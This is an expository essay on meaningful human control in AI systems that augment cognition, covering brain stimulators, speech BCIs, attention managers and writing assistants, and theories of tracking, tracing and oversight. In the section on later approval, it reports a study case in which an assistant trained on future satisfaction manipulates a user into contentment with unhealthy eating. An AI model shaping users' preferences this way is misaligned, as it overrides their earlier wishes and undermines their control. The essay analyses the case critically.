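# Human Control and User Understanding in AI Systems That Augment Cognition

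## How AI systems intervene in thinking, attention and brain activity

A cognitive augmentation system is a technology that supports, extends or alters a person's attention, memory, judgment, expression or brain activity. These systems range from language models that help people write to electrodes that stimulate the brain. A technical group of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society works on such systems and describes its aim as extending a user's abilities with computing designed around the bottlenecks, limitations and biases of human cognition. A cognitive intervention is a single act by which a cognitive augmentation system changes what a person notices, thinks, says or feels. Examples include holding back a notification, suggesting a sentence and raising the strength of a brain stimulator.

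Some of these systems treat illness and others add to the abilities of healthy people. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, define human enhancement as technology that improves someone's functioning beyond what counts as normal, or that adds a capability people ordinarily lack. Restoring health does not qualify by itself, but a treatment can also be an enhancement, as when a paralysed person regains the ability to use a computer by controlling it with brain signals, which people ordinarily cannot do. Erler and Müller distinguish enhancements from tools such as calculators, which produce the right answer without making their users any better at multiplication. Their broader term, intellectual augmentation, covers both true enhancements and tools that improve a person's decisions or mental performance.

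### The closed loop

Many of these systems work in a closed loop. They measure a person's state, act on it, measure again and adjust without waiting for a request. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) describes any such loop with three functions. The input function represents the current state, the reference function holds the desired state, and the output function acts to reduce the difference. A technician performs all three when reading an oven's thermometer, keeping a target temperature in mind and turning a dial, and so does an automatic controller. A person's attention and workload are harder to measure than an oven's temperature because no instrument reads them directly. So the system has to record a signal, infer the person's state from it, choose an intervention, carry it out and measure again.

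The U.S. Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, began paying for such loops in 2001 under the name "augmented cognition", according to AFCEA, an association for military communications. Schmorrow and Kruse (2002), in *Tomorrow’s Human Computer Interaction from Vision to Reality*, gave the program's goal as at least a tenfold increase in the information that a person and a computer could manage together. One product of the program was Honeywell's Communications Scheduler, meant for soldiers who miss radio messages in the middle of a fight. Dorneich, Whitlow and colleagues (2004), in *Closing the Loop of an Adaptive System with Cognitive State*, describe how it worked. Sensors recorded brain waves through the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG), along with heartbeat, pupil size, skin conductance and muscle tension. From these recordings the software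 computed five "cognitive gauges". The engagement gauge, for instance, was the ratio

engagement = β / (α + θ)

where the Greek letters stand for the power of the EEG signal in three frequency bands, and a high value counted as a sign of focused attention. Before each message the scheduler combined the gauges for engagement, arousal and stress and selected one of four actions: play the message after a normal tone, play it after a more striking tone, show it as text, or hold it until the mission was over. After playing a message it used the two remaining gauges to estimate whether the listener had had attention to spare. If not, it played the message again.

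Twelve men with some experience of shooter games tried the system in a simulated town. Under high workload, they understood messages better with the scheduler on, but they took longer to reach their objective because the warning tones sometimes led them to stop and wait. The system's inferences about whether they had understood a message were rough. The scheduler repeated 71.6% of the messages that participants had failed to acknowledge, but also 23.7% of those they had acknowledged. Since participants acknowledged 72.5% of messages at first hearing, these rates imply that nearly half of all repeats were of messages already acknowledged. Dorneich and colleagues suggest that participants acknowledged some of these messages automatically, without taking them in. The acknowledgement and the gauge reading conflict in such cases, and the reported figures are not enough to tell which was right.

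The Honeywell system used a learned model to detect the brain's response to the alert tone, then chose an intervention from a short fixed menu. Newer designs use learned models for more of the loop. *AdaptiveCoPilot* (2025) describes a cockpit assistant that estimates a pilot's workload with a light-based brain sensor and uses a large language model to adapt what the pilot sees, hears and reads. Eight licensed pilots in a virtual-reality cockpit finished tasks faster with it and were more often at a suitable level of workload. This shows that the design can work, but the sample is too small to establish how well. In *Artificial Intelligence for Attention Management in Human-Machine Cooperation*, Wintersberger and Michahelles propose timing interruptions with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Interventions don't always reduce workload. For example, *Workload-Aware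 Systems and Interfaces for Cognitive Augmentation* (2020) describes interfaces that give less help when they detect boredom.

Schrills and Franke attribute much of the new difficulty to the input function. A learned model turns raw signals into an abstract state through a series of intermediate estimates, which can affect the system's behaviour as much as the later decision does. The user normally sees only whether a message arrives.

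### Four running cases

Adaptive deep brain stimulation (aDBS) treats Parkinson's disease by stimulating the brain through implanted electrodes and automatically adjusting the stimulation in response to recorded brain signals. It usually tracks the strength of beta oscillations, rhythmic activity at 13 to 30 hertz that accompanies slow and stiff movement. The device maker Medtronic (2025) announced in February 2025 that the U.S. Food and Drug Administration had approved its version, which it calls the world's first for Parkinson's. According to Medtronic's *BrainSense™ Adaptive DBS (aDBS) ADAPT-PD clinical trial overview*, a clinician sets the minimum and maximum strength of stimulation and the signal thresholds at which the device responds. In one mode, the device uses a single threshold and adjusts stimulation within milliseconds. In the other, it raises or lowers stimulation over minutes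 when the signal leaves the target range between two thresholds.

A brain-computer interface (BCI) turns recorded brain activity into commands, text or speech. The user of a speech BCI tries to speak, and electrodes pick up the signals that would normally drive the muscles of the mouth and larynx. A learned model, called the decoder, estimates which sounds the user is attempting, and a language model assembles them into probable words and sentences. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, a June 2026 case study in *Nature Medicine*, describes a man with paralysis and severely impaired speech from amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. Over nearly two years, he used his device at home for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present, produced 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute, and kept a full-time job. When he attempted words shown on a screen,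 the system got more than 99% of them right. He rated 92% of the sentences he composed himself as at least mostly correct.

An attention manager estimates how busy the user's mind is and postpones notifications accordingly. *Explainability Challenges in Continuous Invisible AI for Self-Augmentation* (Talypova and Wintersberger, 2023) describes such systems as running in the background, collecting data from various sensors and gradually influencing behaviour. *Evaluating the Effect of Different Multitasking Conditions in AI-Supported Attention Management Systems* (Lingler, Talypova and Wintersberger, 2025) examines how the user's mix of tasks matters to these systems. *Toward Neurodivergent-Aware Productivity* (2025) presents a related assistant for professionals with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. It infers states such as drift, hyperfocus or emotional fatigue and responds with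 a small prompt or cue, which the user can override. Its designers deliberately left out scores and rankings so that the assistant keeps no record of performance.

Language-model assistants such as ChatGPT help people draft, revise and reason. Schrills and Franke analyse one writing the opening sentence of a scientific article. For input, it may start from the user's prompt and add an online search, which requires deciding when it has searched enough. To settle the reference, it may ask what tone the user wants or generate samples to choose from. While producing the sentence, it may check spelling or grammar when its confidence in a word is low. Each of these is a smaller loop inside the main one. Schrills and Franke offer the analysis as a framework for designers and say its predictions about user behaviour still need testing.

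Sources disagree on how widely brain stimulators use machine learning. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on neural interfaces, calls reinforcement learning and related search methods the dominant approach to choosing stimulation settings. The clinical literature suggests otherwise. In *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues (2026) review current systems and find that the controllers use one or two thresholds and that machine learning is still mostly a prospect. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues (2025) likewise report in *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* that the more advanced control algorithms are still rarely used in humans in real time. Brain stimulation, the most intrusive of the four cases, therefore has the simplest decision rule.

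| Case | Sensing | Inference | Choice of intervention | What the user normally sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive brain stimulator | Brain signals near the electrodes | Fixed calculation of beta strength | Thresholds and limits from a clinician | Changes in symptoms or side effects |
| Speech BCI | Brain signals of attempted speech | Learned decoder estimates sounds | Language model selects likely words | Text on a screen, or a synthetic voice |
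| Attention manager | Device, activity or body sensors | Model of mental state, often learned | Rules, or a learned policy in some proposals | Notifications that come late |
| Writing and reasoning assistant | Prompt, draft, search results | Language model interprets the request | Language model composes the reply | The reply, sometimes a question first |

### A classification of systems

Talypova and Wintersberger sort AI systems along three dimensions. The first is whether a system replaces people, as a customer-service chatbot does, or augments them, as a diagnostic aid does. The second is whether it works discretely, responding only to commands, or continuously, running in the background over long periods and producing outputs while the user acts. The third is whether the user is an agent or an object. The user is an agent when person and system work together on something else, such as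 a text or a city's traffic, and an object when the system works on the person's own state or habits, as a sleep app does.

All four running cases augment people. Talypova and Wintersberger use the attention manager as an example of continuous AI with the user as object, and the brain stimulator fits the same category. They treat AI writing support as discrete, with the user as agent. The speech BCI is harder to classify because its user is clearly an agent and starts every sentence, as in discrete use, but the system decodes while the user tries to speak, for hours a day, as in continuous use.

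The scheme comes from a position paper and classifies uses better than machines. It lists industrial robots under both replacement and augmentation, and a language model's category also depends on how it is used. Someone who asks for a grammar check is using the model to work on a text, but if they talk through a hard decision with it, the model may influence their own judgment.

### Acting on the user and acting on the world

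Talypova and Wintersberger observe that a smart home that changes the room temperature for reasons nobody follows is tolerable as long as the residents do not freeze. The residents can check the result, and the heating leaves their standards of comfort largely unchanged. A system that works on attention, mood or judgment affects the faculties a person would use to assess it. Even if such a system starts out aligned with the user's goals, Talypova and Wintersberger ask whether those goals will still be in place after the modification. A delayed notification raises a simpler version of the problem, because the user cannot judge whether a hidden message is worth an interruption.

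When a system acts on a person, it can also change the signals it measures, making them harder to interpret. Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026), in *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, trained decoders to tell from deep brain signals whether people with Parkinson's disease were sitting, standing or walking. Decoders trained on recordings made without treatment averaged 66.5% on an accuracy measure when participants were untreated, but only 38.2% when they received medication and stimulation, because the treatment had shifted the signals. Scafa and colleagues therefore trained separate decoders for different treatment conditions and a classifier that switches between them.

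Interventions on the user differ in how easily the user can refuse them. Attention augmentation, as Erler and Müller use the term, includes both a device that stimulates the brain to sharpen focus and one that alerts the wearer to a lapse. The wearer can ignore an alert, but stimulation takes effect without the wearer deciding anything. Interventions also differ in timing. With discrete AI, a person can at least trace a result to the request that produced it. The effects of continuous AI build up gradually, and Talypova and Wintersberger point out that this leaves no clear point at which the user could have stepped in. The boundary between intervening on the user and on the user's work is not sharp, since a suggested sentence changes a document and also presents the writer with a thought.

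What a person can know about such a system depends on three related properties. Transparency is the extent to which people can find out that a system is operating, what it does and what information it uses. Interpretability is the extent to which a person can follow how the system's inputs lead to its outputs. An explanation is an account, for a particular person, of why the system produced a certain output. A system can have one of these without the others. For example, almost anyone can follow the rule a two-threshold stimulator uses, but a patient who feels stiffer in the late afternoon may be unable to tell whether the cause is the device, a late dose of medication or the disease.

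## What makes human control meaningful

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, which, once launched, select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, the British organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in a 2013 report, and by 2014 it had become central to United Nations talks on such weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, credit Article 36 with making the case that international law should require such control over each attack. Critics of the weapons doubted that a machine could reliably tell a civilian from a combatant. Some also held that no machine should decide whether a person lives or dies, however well it performed, and many feared that nobody could fairly be blamed for an unlawful killing.

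Philosophers and engineers have since applied the idea to cars, hiring software and surgical robots. In general terms, human control is meaningful when it keeps a system responsive to human reasons and keeps someone responsible for what the system does.

### Why being "in the loop" is not enough

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that a person does not control a system merely because it needs their approval to act, a common safeguard known as keeping a person "in the loop". Their example, from the weapons debate, is an operator whose only task is to press a button when a light comes on. Pressing the button makes a causal difference, but the operator has too little information and too few options to influence what happens. Even an operator with enough of both may be unable to respond properly under the circumstances or may misjudge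 what the system can do.

Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes a civilian case in which Herbert, a personnel executive, has the final say over hiring. He follows an accredited system's recommendation to reject an applicant, but the recommendation stems from a bias against Black women. The system gives no reasons, and Herbert has good grounds for thinking it fair. He knows that he is rejecting someone but has no way to know that he is discriminating. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert does not deserve blame, cannot explain why the system discriminated, and has revealed nothing about his own values by following it. Institutions may blame such a person anyway. Santoni de Sio, Mecacci and colleagues (2022), in *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, use the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of drivers who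 take the blame for something they could not control.

Control does not require a person to approve every action either. Some participants in the weapons debate insisted that a person must decide shortly before each attack, while others replied that a commander can stay in control by planning the mission properly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, but they doubt that commanders understand the weapons well enough to keep control through planning alone. Whether control requires approval of each action matters for adaptive brain stimulators, because no patient or clinician could approve adjustments that a device makes within milliseconds.

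### Guidance control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on a theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. The theory is compatibilist, meaning that people can be responsible for their actions even if those actions have ordinary causes in their brains and circumstances. This makes it a suitable starting point for a theory about machines, because if responsibility required a special human power to act free of such causes, people might lose responsibility whenever they delegated a decision to a machine.

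Fischer and Ravizza use the term "guidance control" for the kind of control that responsibility requires. A person has guidance control over an action when the process that led to it, which Fischer and Ravizza call the mechanism, responds to reasons and is the person's own.

A mechanism responds to reasons if, in a wide enough range of situations, a person using it would recognise a strong reason to act differently and act on that reason. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and accept that they ought to go out, but still be unable to leave the house. Their mechanism is unresponsive because recognising the reason doesn't lead them to act. Addiction, potent drugs and direct manipulation of the brain can also make a mechanism unresponsive. The test is how the person's actual mechanism would work in other situations, whether or not the person could have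 brought those situations about.

A mechanism is the person's own if they have taken responsibility for it. They must see that their decisions affect the world and that others may therefore react morally to them, and they must have appropriate evidence for both beliefs. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin still owns the decision, because they knew the method was random when they chose it. Ownership fails in cases of brainwashing, subliminal persuasion and strong nudging, because although the victim may respond to reasons perfectly well, they do so through a mechanism they have grounds to disown.

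### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the mechanism through which people act. They turn the two conditions of guidance control into conditions on the system and the people around it.

The first condition, tracking, adapts responsiveness to reasons. A system satisfies it if the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human moral reasons and to the relevant facts of the situation. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. On Nozick's account, a person knows a proposition P only if P is true, the person believes P, and two further conditions hold:

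- if P were false, the person would not believe P;
- if P were true, the person would believe P.

A thermometer tracks temperature in this sense. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues point out in *Meaningful human control* (2021) that the mercury moves with the temperature and stays still when only the humidity changes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to separate wolves from huskies. It classified new pictures correctly, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf. So a good record does not establish tracking, which depends on what the system would do if the facts or the reasons were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a probabilistic system can qualify if it is reliable enough for its purpose.

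The second condition, tracing, adapts ownership. Theorists of responsibility use tracing to explain why a drunk driver is to blame for a crash even though they could no longer control the car. The driver's responsibility traces back to their choice to drink, knowing that they would drive. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea to chains of people and machines. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects its use may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects.

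The same person must meet both requirements. Suppose that a weapon's programmers know its limits but assume that military commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept this responsibility but overrate the weapon because they lack training. Nobody satisfies tracing, even though the knowledge and the sense of responsibility both exist among the people involved.

Meaningful control does not guarantee good conduct. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who, to carry out an unlawful attack, knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. Both conditions for meaningful control hold, because the weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is plainly to blame.

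### Tracking and tracing in an attention manager

An imaginary accountant who uses an attention manager illustrates the two conditions, tracking and tracing. She wants to work undisturbed but also to hear at once if her daughter's school calls. Tracking holds because the manager puts the school through, holds back newsletters, and lets a client's messages through when she says she is waiting for them. Tracing holds because she knows that the manager estimates her workload from her typing and heart rate and makes more mistakes when she is ill, and she accepts that colleagues may blame her if she misses something urgent.

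Tracking could fail because the manager gets the facts wrong. If it treats fast typing as concentration, it will interrupt her whenever she stops typing to think through a difficult problem. It could also judge her workload correctly and still fail to respond to her reasons. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes a research leader whose AI agent handles her correspondence. The agent has a sound justification for declining each meeting, such as a full calendar. But over a week, the refusals fall disproportionately on students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The leader is committed to mentoring and would reject this pattern, but no single refusal reveals it.

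The distinction between proximal and distal reasons in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) explains this case. Proximal reasons are close to an action, like the intention to decline a particular meeting, while distal reasons are broader and more remote, like a commitment to one's students. A system can follow the proximal reasons faultlessly while neglecting the distal ones. The accountant's manager would do this if it learned to delay messages from junior colleagues because she usually answers them last. Tracing could still hold, provided that the manager keeps a log that would let her discover the pattern and she accepts responsibility for the delays.

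Tracing can fail even if the manager makes no mistakes. Suppose it delivers exactly the messages the accountant would want, but her employer installed it and she believes it only mutes sounds. The engineers know when it goes wrong but assume customers will set up their own exceptions for urgent messages. The employer accepts responsibility for the software but assumes it needs no exceptions. As with the programmers and commanders, nobody both understands the system and recognises their responsibility for it, so probably nobody will notice a missing exception until an important message arrives late.

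### Conditions for designers and overseers

Tracking and tracing are abstract, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties to help engineers build systems that satisfy them.

The first property is an explicit "moral operational design domain". Car makers already specify the roads and weather in which an automated system can drive. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also specify where the system ought to operate, given the values at stake. For example, an attention manager might be able to filter messages from a hospital ward even though it ought not to.

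Second, people and AI must have compatible representations of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is doing what. A driver is in immediate danger if they believe the car is steering when it has left the steering to them.

Third, people need enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt an ordering from earlier work on human-machine systems:

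ability ≥ authority ≥ responsibility

A person should have authority only over what they are able to control, and responsibility only for what they have authority over. Formal authority is therefore not enough to make control meaningful. A manager may have the final say on hiring but simply approve the software's list, and a driver who is allowed to take over from an automated system at any time can lose the skill to do so without practice.

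The fourth property is an explicit link between the system's actions and human decisions. People should know when they make a decision that they are responsible for it, even if a machine will carry it out. Afterwards, it should be easy to find the human decisions that led to a given outcome. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge that this may demand more than the original tracing condition. Their list of properties is a reasoned proposal rather than an experimental result. They developed it through structured discussion among engineers, designers and philosophers and illustrated it with automated cars and hiring software.

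In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the main aim of oversight to be reducing risk and hold that the person overseeing a system is effective if and only if four conditions are met. The table applies these conditions to someone who oversees their own attention manager.

| Condition | What it means | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects | The "pause" button removes an icon but releases no messages |
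| Epistemic access | The person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the remedy | The user cannot tell that a message is waiting |
| Self-control | The person can decide on any available course of action and follow it through | The user is too exhausted to keep checking the queue |
| Fitting intentions | The person wants to do what the role requires | The user enjoys the quiet and ignores its cost to colleagues |

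Sterz and colleagues call a control like this pause button a "pseudo-option", because it only seems to give the person influence. They argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, which yields a short formula:

effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

Fitting intentions can be hard to ensure when one person has two roles. Sterz and colleagues describe a personnel manager who must both correct unfair recommendations and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper, the two duties conflict. The user of an attention manager faces a similar conflict when a deadline makes them reluctant to check what the system is hiding.

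### What the control is for

How much human control is enough, and who should have it, depends on its purpose. If the purpose is safety, evidence about errors should determine where to involve a person, and a machine working alone may do better in some tasks. If the purpose is responsibility, someone must clearly be answerable, but that person need not be directly involved when the system acts. Dignity can require a human to make the final decision, such as whether to end a life, even if a machine would be equally accurate. Consent requires the people affected to understand a system well enough to accept it or object. Institutions sometimes also want human control to maintain public trust, and then the appearance of control may be enough, as when a backup driver reassures pedestrians without making the car safer.

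These purposes can have different requirements, even in a single device. In an adaptive brain stimulator, safety may favour limits that only a clinician can change, while consent requires the patient to understand what the device may do within those limits. A button that reassures the patient but hardly affects stimulation would support trust at most. The information people need also depends on the purpose. Someone concerned only with safety may only need to know when not to rely on a system, but deciding whether to accept its effects on oneself requires knowing more. Sterz and colleagues wrote their conditions with risk in mind, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were concerned with risk and responsibility. Neither account starts from consent, which becomes central when a system acts on its own user.

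### Is the concept too vague?

Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition and that the United States has criticised it as subjective. Terms such as "relevant reasons" and "sufficient knowledge" leave a lot to judgment. Sterz and colleagues defend this looseness. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough to let the admissions committee disregard the ranking. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and call an overseer effective if the oversight is effective enough for the setting.

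Others have tried to make the concept measurable. Santoni de Sio and colleagues describe a scoring procedure for tracing in automated driving. Assessors rate everyone involved on a six-point scale for four aspects: exercising operational control, being involved at all, being able to understand and use the system, and understanding their own moral responsibility. For each aspect the assessors keep the highest rating that anyone receives, and the lowest of these four figures becomes the final score:

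final score = the minimum across aspects of (the maximum across people)

The procedure can locate a weak link, but as described it misses the gap between programmers and commanders. Suppose the programmers score 6 for understanding the system and 1 for recognising their responsibility, the commanders score the reverse, and someone scores 6 on each of the other aspects. The final score is then 6 out of 6, although nobody satisfies tracing. To detect the gap, assessors would have to take the lower of each person's ratings for understanding and responsibility, and then take the highest of those results, which is 1 in this example.

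Researchers can also measure meaningful human control partly by asking users. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines drivers' reports of how much control they feel they have with measures of their behaviour in partially automated cars. This helps make the concept testable, but it covers only the driver, and drivers may have more or less control than they feel they have.

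Some of the vagueness comes from the word "control". In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that control is relative to a person or group and to a level, so one party can have it where another has lost it. Their definition is useful for cognitive augmentation because it covers choosing goals as well as reaching them, but it does not settle who is responsible when something goes wrong, which is the purpose of tracing. The objection is therefore right that "meaningful human control" is not a precise standard until someone specifies whose control is at issue and for what purpose, but assessors can then test much of it.

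### Whose reasons should a system track?

The definition of tracking requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people with different values may therefore disagree about whether a system satisfies it. They regard choosing which reasons count as a moral decision that designers must make in each setting. An automated car, for example, should follow society's traffic rules rather than one driver's interpretation of them. Santoni de Sio and colleagues likewise say that societies should not settle this choice permanently. They suggest arranging the people involved and their reasons on a scale from proximal to distal, to show who influences a system and how.

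Such a scale does not determine which reasons should take priority. Kozlovski discusses a version in which a proximal reason can never override a more distal one, so that a car takes back control from its driver to prevent a collision. This rule is sensible for a car, but in an attention manager it would let a person's long-term plans override every present wish, including the wish to take an evening off.

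Another suggestion is that systems should track only good reasons, meaning considerations that count in favour of an action whatever the user wants. Kozlovski tests this with two passengers. One wants an automated car to run over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge, and the car seems right to refuse. The other is a gambling addict going to a casino to gamble away a child's college fund. The decision is terrible, but it is much less clear that a car should overrule it. The suggestion also makes it harder to assign responsibility. If a good reason is a reason for everybody, then a system that tracks it could be anyone's. Baum and colleagues reply that many reasons apply to people through their roles. The research leader has a duty to her students because she supervises them, so an agent that respects the duty is tracking her reasons. They accept that this limits their account to cases in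 which someone has such a role. The account therefore helps less with a person who uses an attention manager to read more novels.

Sometimes even all of a person's reasons together do not settle what to do. Kozlovski uses the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither option may be better, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal and toss a coin. Kozlovski describes a view on which people in such cases shape who they are by committing to one option. If that view is right, a language-model assistant that recommended law would be making a choice that the user's reasons do not settle, and there is good reason for it to let the user choose instead. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

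### When the designer has control and the user does not

The tracing condition requires at least one suitable person, who need not be the user. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) notes that the account suits systems with many people behind them, and that under this account such a system is controlled if the conditions hold for some of those people. An engineer who understands an attention manager and accepts responsibility for it could therefore satisfy the tracing condition even if its million users understand nothing about it.

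Santoni de Sio and colleagues reply that several people can control the same system to different degrees, and that the people who satisfy tracing need not be the people whose reasons the system tracks. This answers the question of who is responsible but does not help the users. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's discussion of pilots supports a stronger reply. Before relying on a collision-avoidance system, a pilot has a duty to check, or have others check, that the system will let them do what they ought to do. Designers must not make such checks impossible or unduly difficult. On this view, a designer who leaves users unable to examine an attention manager has failed in a duty to them.

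For some purposes, the user must personally satisfy the tracing condition. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) applies the condition to philosophical writing produced with AI by asking whether the person directing the work understood the result and endorses it as their own contribution. If only an engineer at the AI company understood the argument, the condition would not be met.

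The objection therefore succeeds against using tracing, as it stands, to test the user's control. Fischer and Ravizza's theory required the mechanism to be the agent's own, but the extension to "at least one" person dropped that requirement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare systems that nobody understands and endorses to brainwashing, in which behaviour responds to someone's reasons but not to the agent's. From the user's side, an attention manager that only its designer understands and endorses can be compared to brainwashing in the same way. For cognitive augmentation, tracing must also require that the user be among the people who satisfy it, at least for the effects on their own mind.

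### When the user is also the object

With a weapon, the person in control, the side that benefits and the person under attack are all different. With hiring software, a manager is in control, an employer benefits and an applicant is assessed. When someone chooses an attention manager for themselves, the same person controls it, benefits from it and is affected by it.

Some questions about control are easier when a system mainly affects its own user. People may accept risks for themselves that they could not impose on others, and there is an obvious case for putting the user's own reasons first. But other people still matter. With an attention-management tool, for example, colleagues wait longer for replies, and an employer who pays for the tool may care more about hours worked than about the user's peace of mind.

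The arrangement also removes an independent check, because the user of an attention manager judges the system with the same mind it is designed to change. A hiring manager assessing software does not usually have this problem, although Sterz and colleagues warn that seeing a system's output first can bias the overseer's judgment. If a system also changes what its user cares about, its behaviour may come to match the user's reasons without giving the user any more control.

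Some of Fischer and Ravizza's examples of lost control, such as direct manipulation of the brain and strong nudging, resemble what augmentation systems do. On their theory, a patient whose brain is altered by a stimulator can still have control if they respond to reasons and have taken responsibility for the way they now make decisions. Tracing responsibility back to a person's own earlier choices suggests how a patient could take that responsibility. Someone who understood the possible effects of stimulation when agreeing to it can own later decisions made under its influence, much as a person who tosses a coin owns the result. If the patient agreed without that understanding, responsibility may trace back to the people who should have explained the effects.

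## Control when the system changes the person in charge

A stimulator, an attention manager or a writing assistant can change what its user wants. This creates a difficulty for the idea that users control a system when it responds to their reasons:

1. A user controls a system only if its behaviour follows the user's reasons.
2. A cognitive augmentation system can change those reasons by acting on the user's mood, attention, habits or beliefs.
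3. The system's behaviour can therefore come to match the user's reasons in two ways. The system may adapt to the user, or the user may adapt to the system.
4. If the match exists because the system changed the user, it does not by itself show that the user is in control.

Step 1 applies the tracking condition to the user. Step 2 is factual. Brain stimulation sometimes alters mood and personality, and experiments have measured attitude changes in people who write with AI assistance. Step 4 is more open to dispute, since people adapt to jobs, friends and tools all the time without losing control of their lives. Suppose the accountant with the attention manager used to answer her colleagues within the hour. After a year of delayed messages, she cares much less about them and thinks the manager works perfectly. Her satisfaction doesn't show whether she has outgrown a bad habit or the manager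 has weakened a commitment she had good reason to keep.

### What later approval shows

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman called Alice who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. In one version, the assistant was rewarded during training for her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries raises her satisfaction more than encouraging good habits does, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly content, though her earlier self might have found the outcome horrifying.

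A user's approval of a change is good evidence of control only if the user would not have approved a bad change. Alice's approval is not good evidence, because the assistant produced it along with the change. A stimulator that lifts mood raises the same problem, since a cheerful person is likely to think better of many things, including the stimulator.

Rainey, Olaciregui Dague and Crisp, in *Brain-State Transitions, Responsibility, and Personal Identity*, describe a related "paradox of self-control". They imagine a woman who adjusts her own brain activity to acquire a friend's coolness under pressure. The device makes her nonchalant instead, and she does not notice the mistake because the difference seems unimportant to a nonchalant person. If a change is large and sudden enough, there may be nobody left to judge it, because the person who wanted it has been replaced by the person it produced.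 These cases are speculative, since the technique behind them existed only in computer models when Rainey and colleagues wrote. They recommend gradual changes, which leave time to reflect. But gradual change helps only if the user can see it happening, and the slow effects of continuous AI are easy to miss.

A person's later approval should sometimes count. Someone with severe depression may expect nothing from treatment but be glad of it afterwards. Education and psychotherapy also change what people value. To distinguish such cases from Alice's, we need an account of when a changed desire is still the person's own.

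### When a changed desire is one's own

In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed an influential account of freedom of the will. People have first-order desires, such as a desire to take a drug. They also have what he called second-order volitions, which are desires about which first-order desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict wants the drug but wants to act on the desire to abstain. A "wanton" addict feels the same conflict but has no preference about which desire prevails. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt held that people exercise freedom of the will by bringing their will into line with their second-order volitions.

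Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare illustrate a second-order volition with someone who wants to want to concentrate on their work. Many buyers of an attention manager want the same thing. If the manager weakens the accountant's urge to check messages, Frankfurt's theory implies that it has made her will freer. If it also makes her indifferent to a colleague in trouble, and she wanted to remain someone who cares, the theory implies a loss. But if the manager changes that second-order volition to match her indifference, the conflict disappears and the theory no longer implies that anything is wrong.

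The mood stimulator is a harder test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* record that Frankfurt later appealed to a person's "satisfaction" with their motives, meaning that the person feels no restlessness or resistance towards them. Stimulation that lifts mood could remove restlessness whatever the motives were. More helpfully, Frankfurt allowed in the 1971 paper that a person may notice that the match between their will and their second-order volitions is not their own doing. This makes the origin of the match important, though a contented user may never ask about it.

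Other theories focus on a desire's history. Christman, in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, argues that a full account of self-direction must include the factors that have to be absent. His best-known condition is roughly that a desire is a person's own if they would not have resisted its development had they attended to the process, provided that nothing was impairing their reflection.

This test can be applied to the accountant with a log of the past year that shows the manager holding messages from junior colleagues for longer and longer while her replies grew shorter. Her present indifference is not her own if she would have objected on seeing this pattern develop, but it is her own if she would have welcomed the pattern as what she bought the manager for. A stimulator that lifts mood slightly and leaves judgment intact can also pass the test, but one that causes euphoria and poor self-control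 fails because reflection in that state is unreliable.

Christman's condition still faces two difficulties. First, severe depression, like euphoria, distorts reflection, so a patient's refusal before treatment may deserve as little weight as their approval during euphoria. Second, a user may accept the process only because it has changed what they find acceptable. Requiring unimpaired reflection does not rule this out, because someone can reason well from values that a machine has altered.

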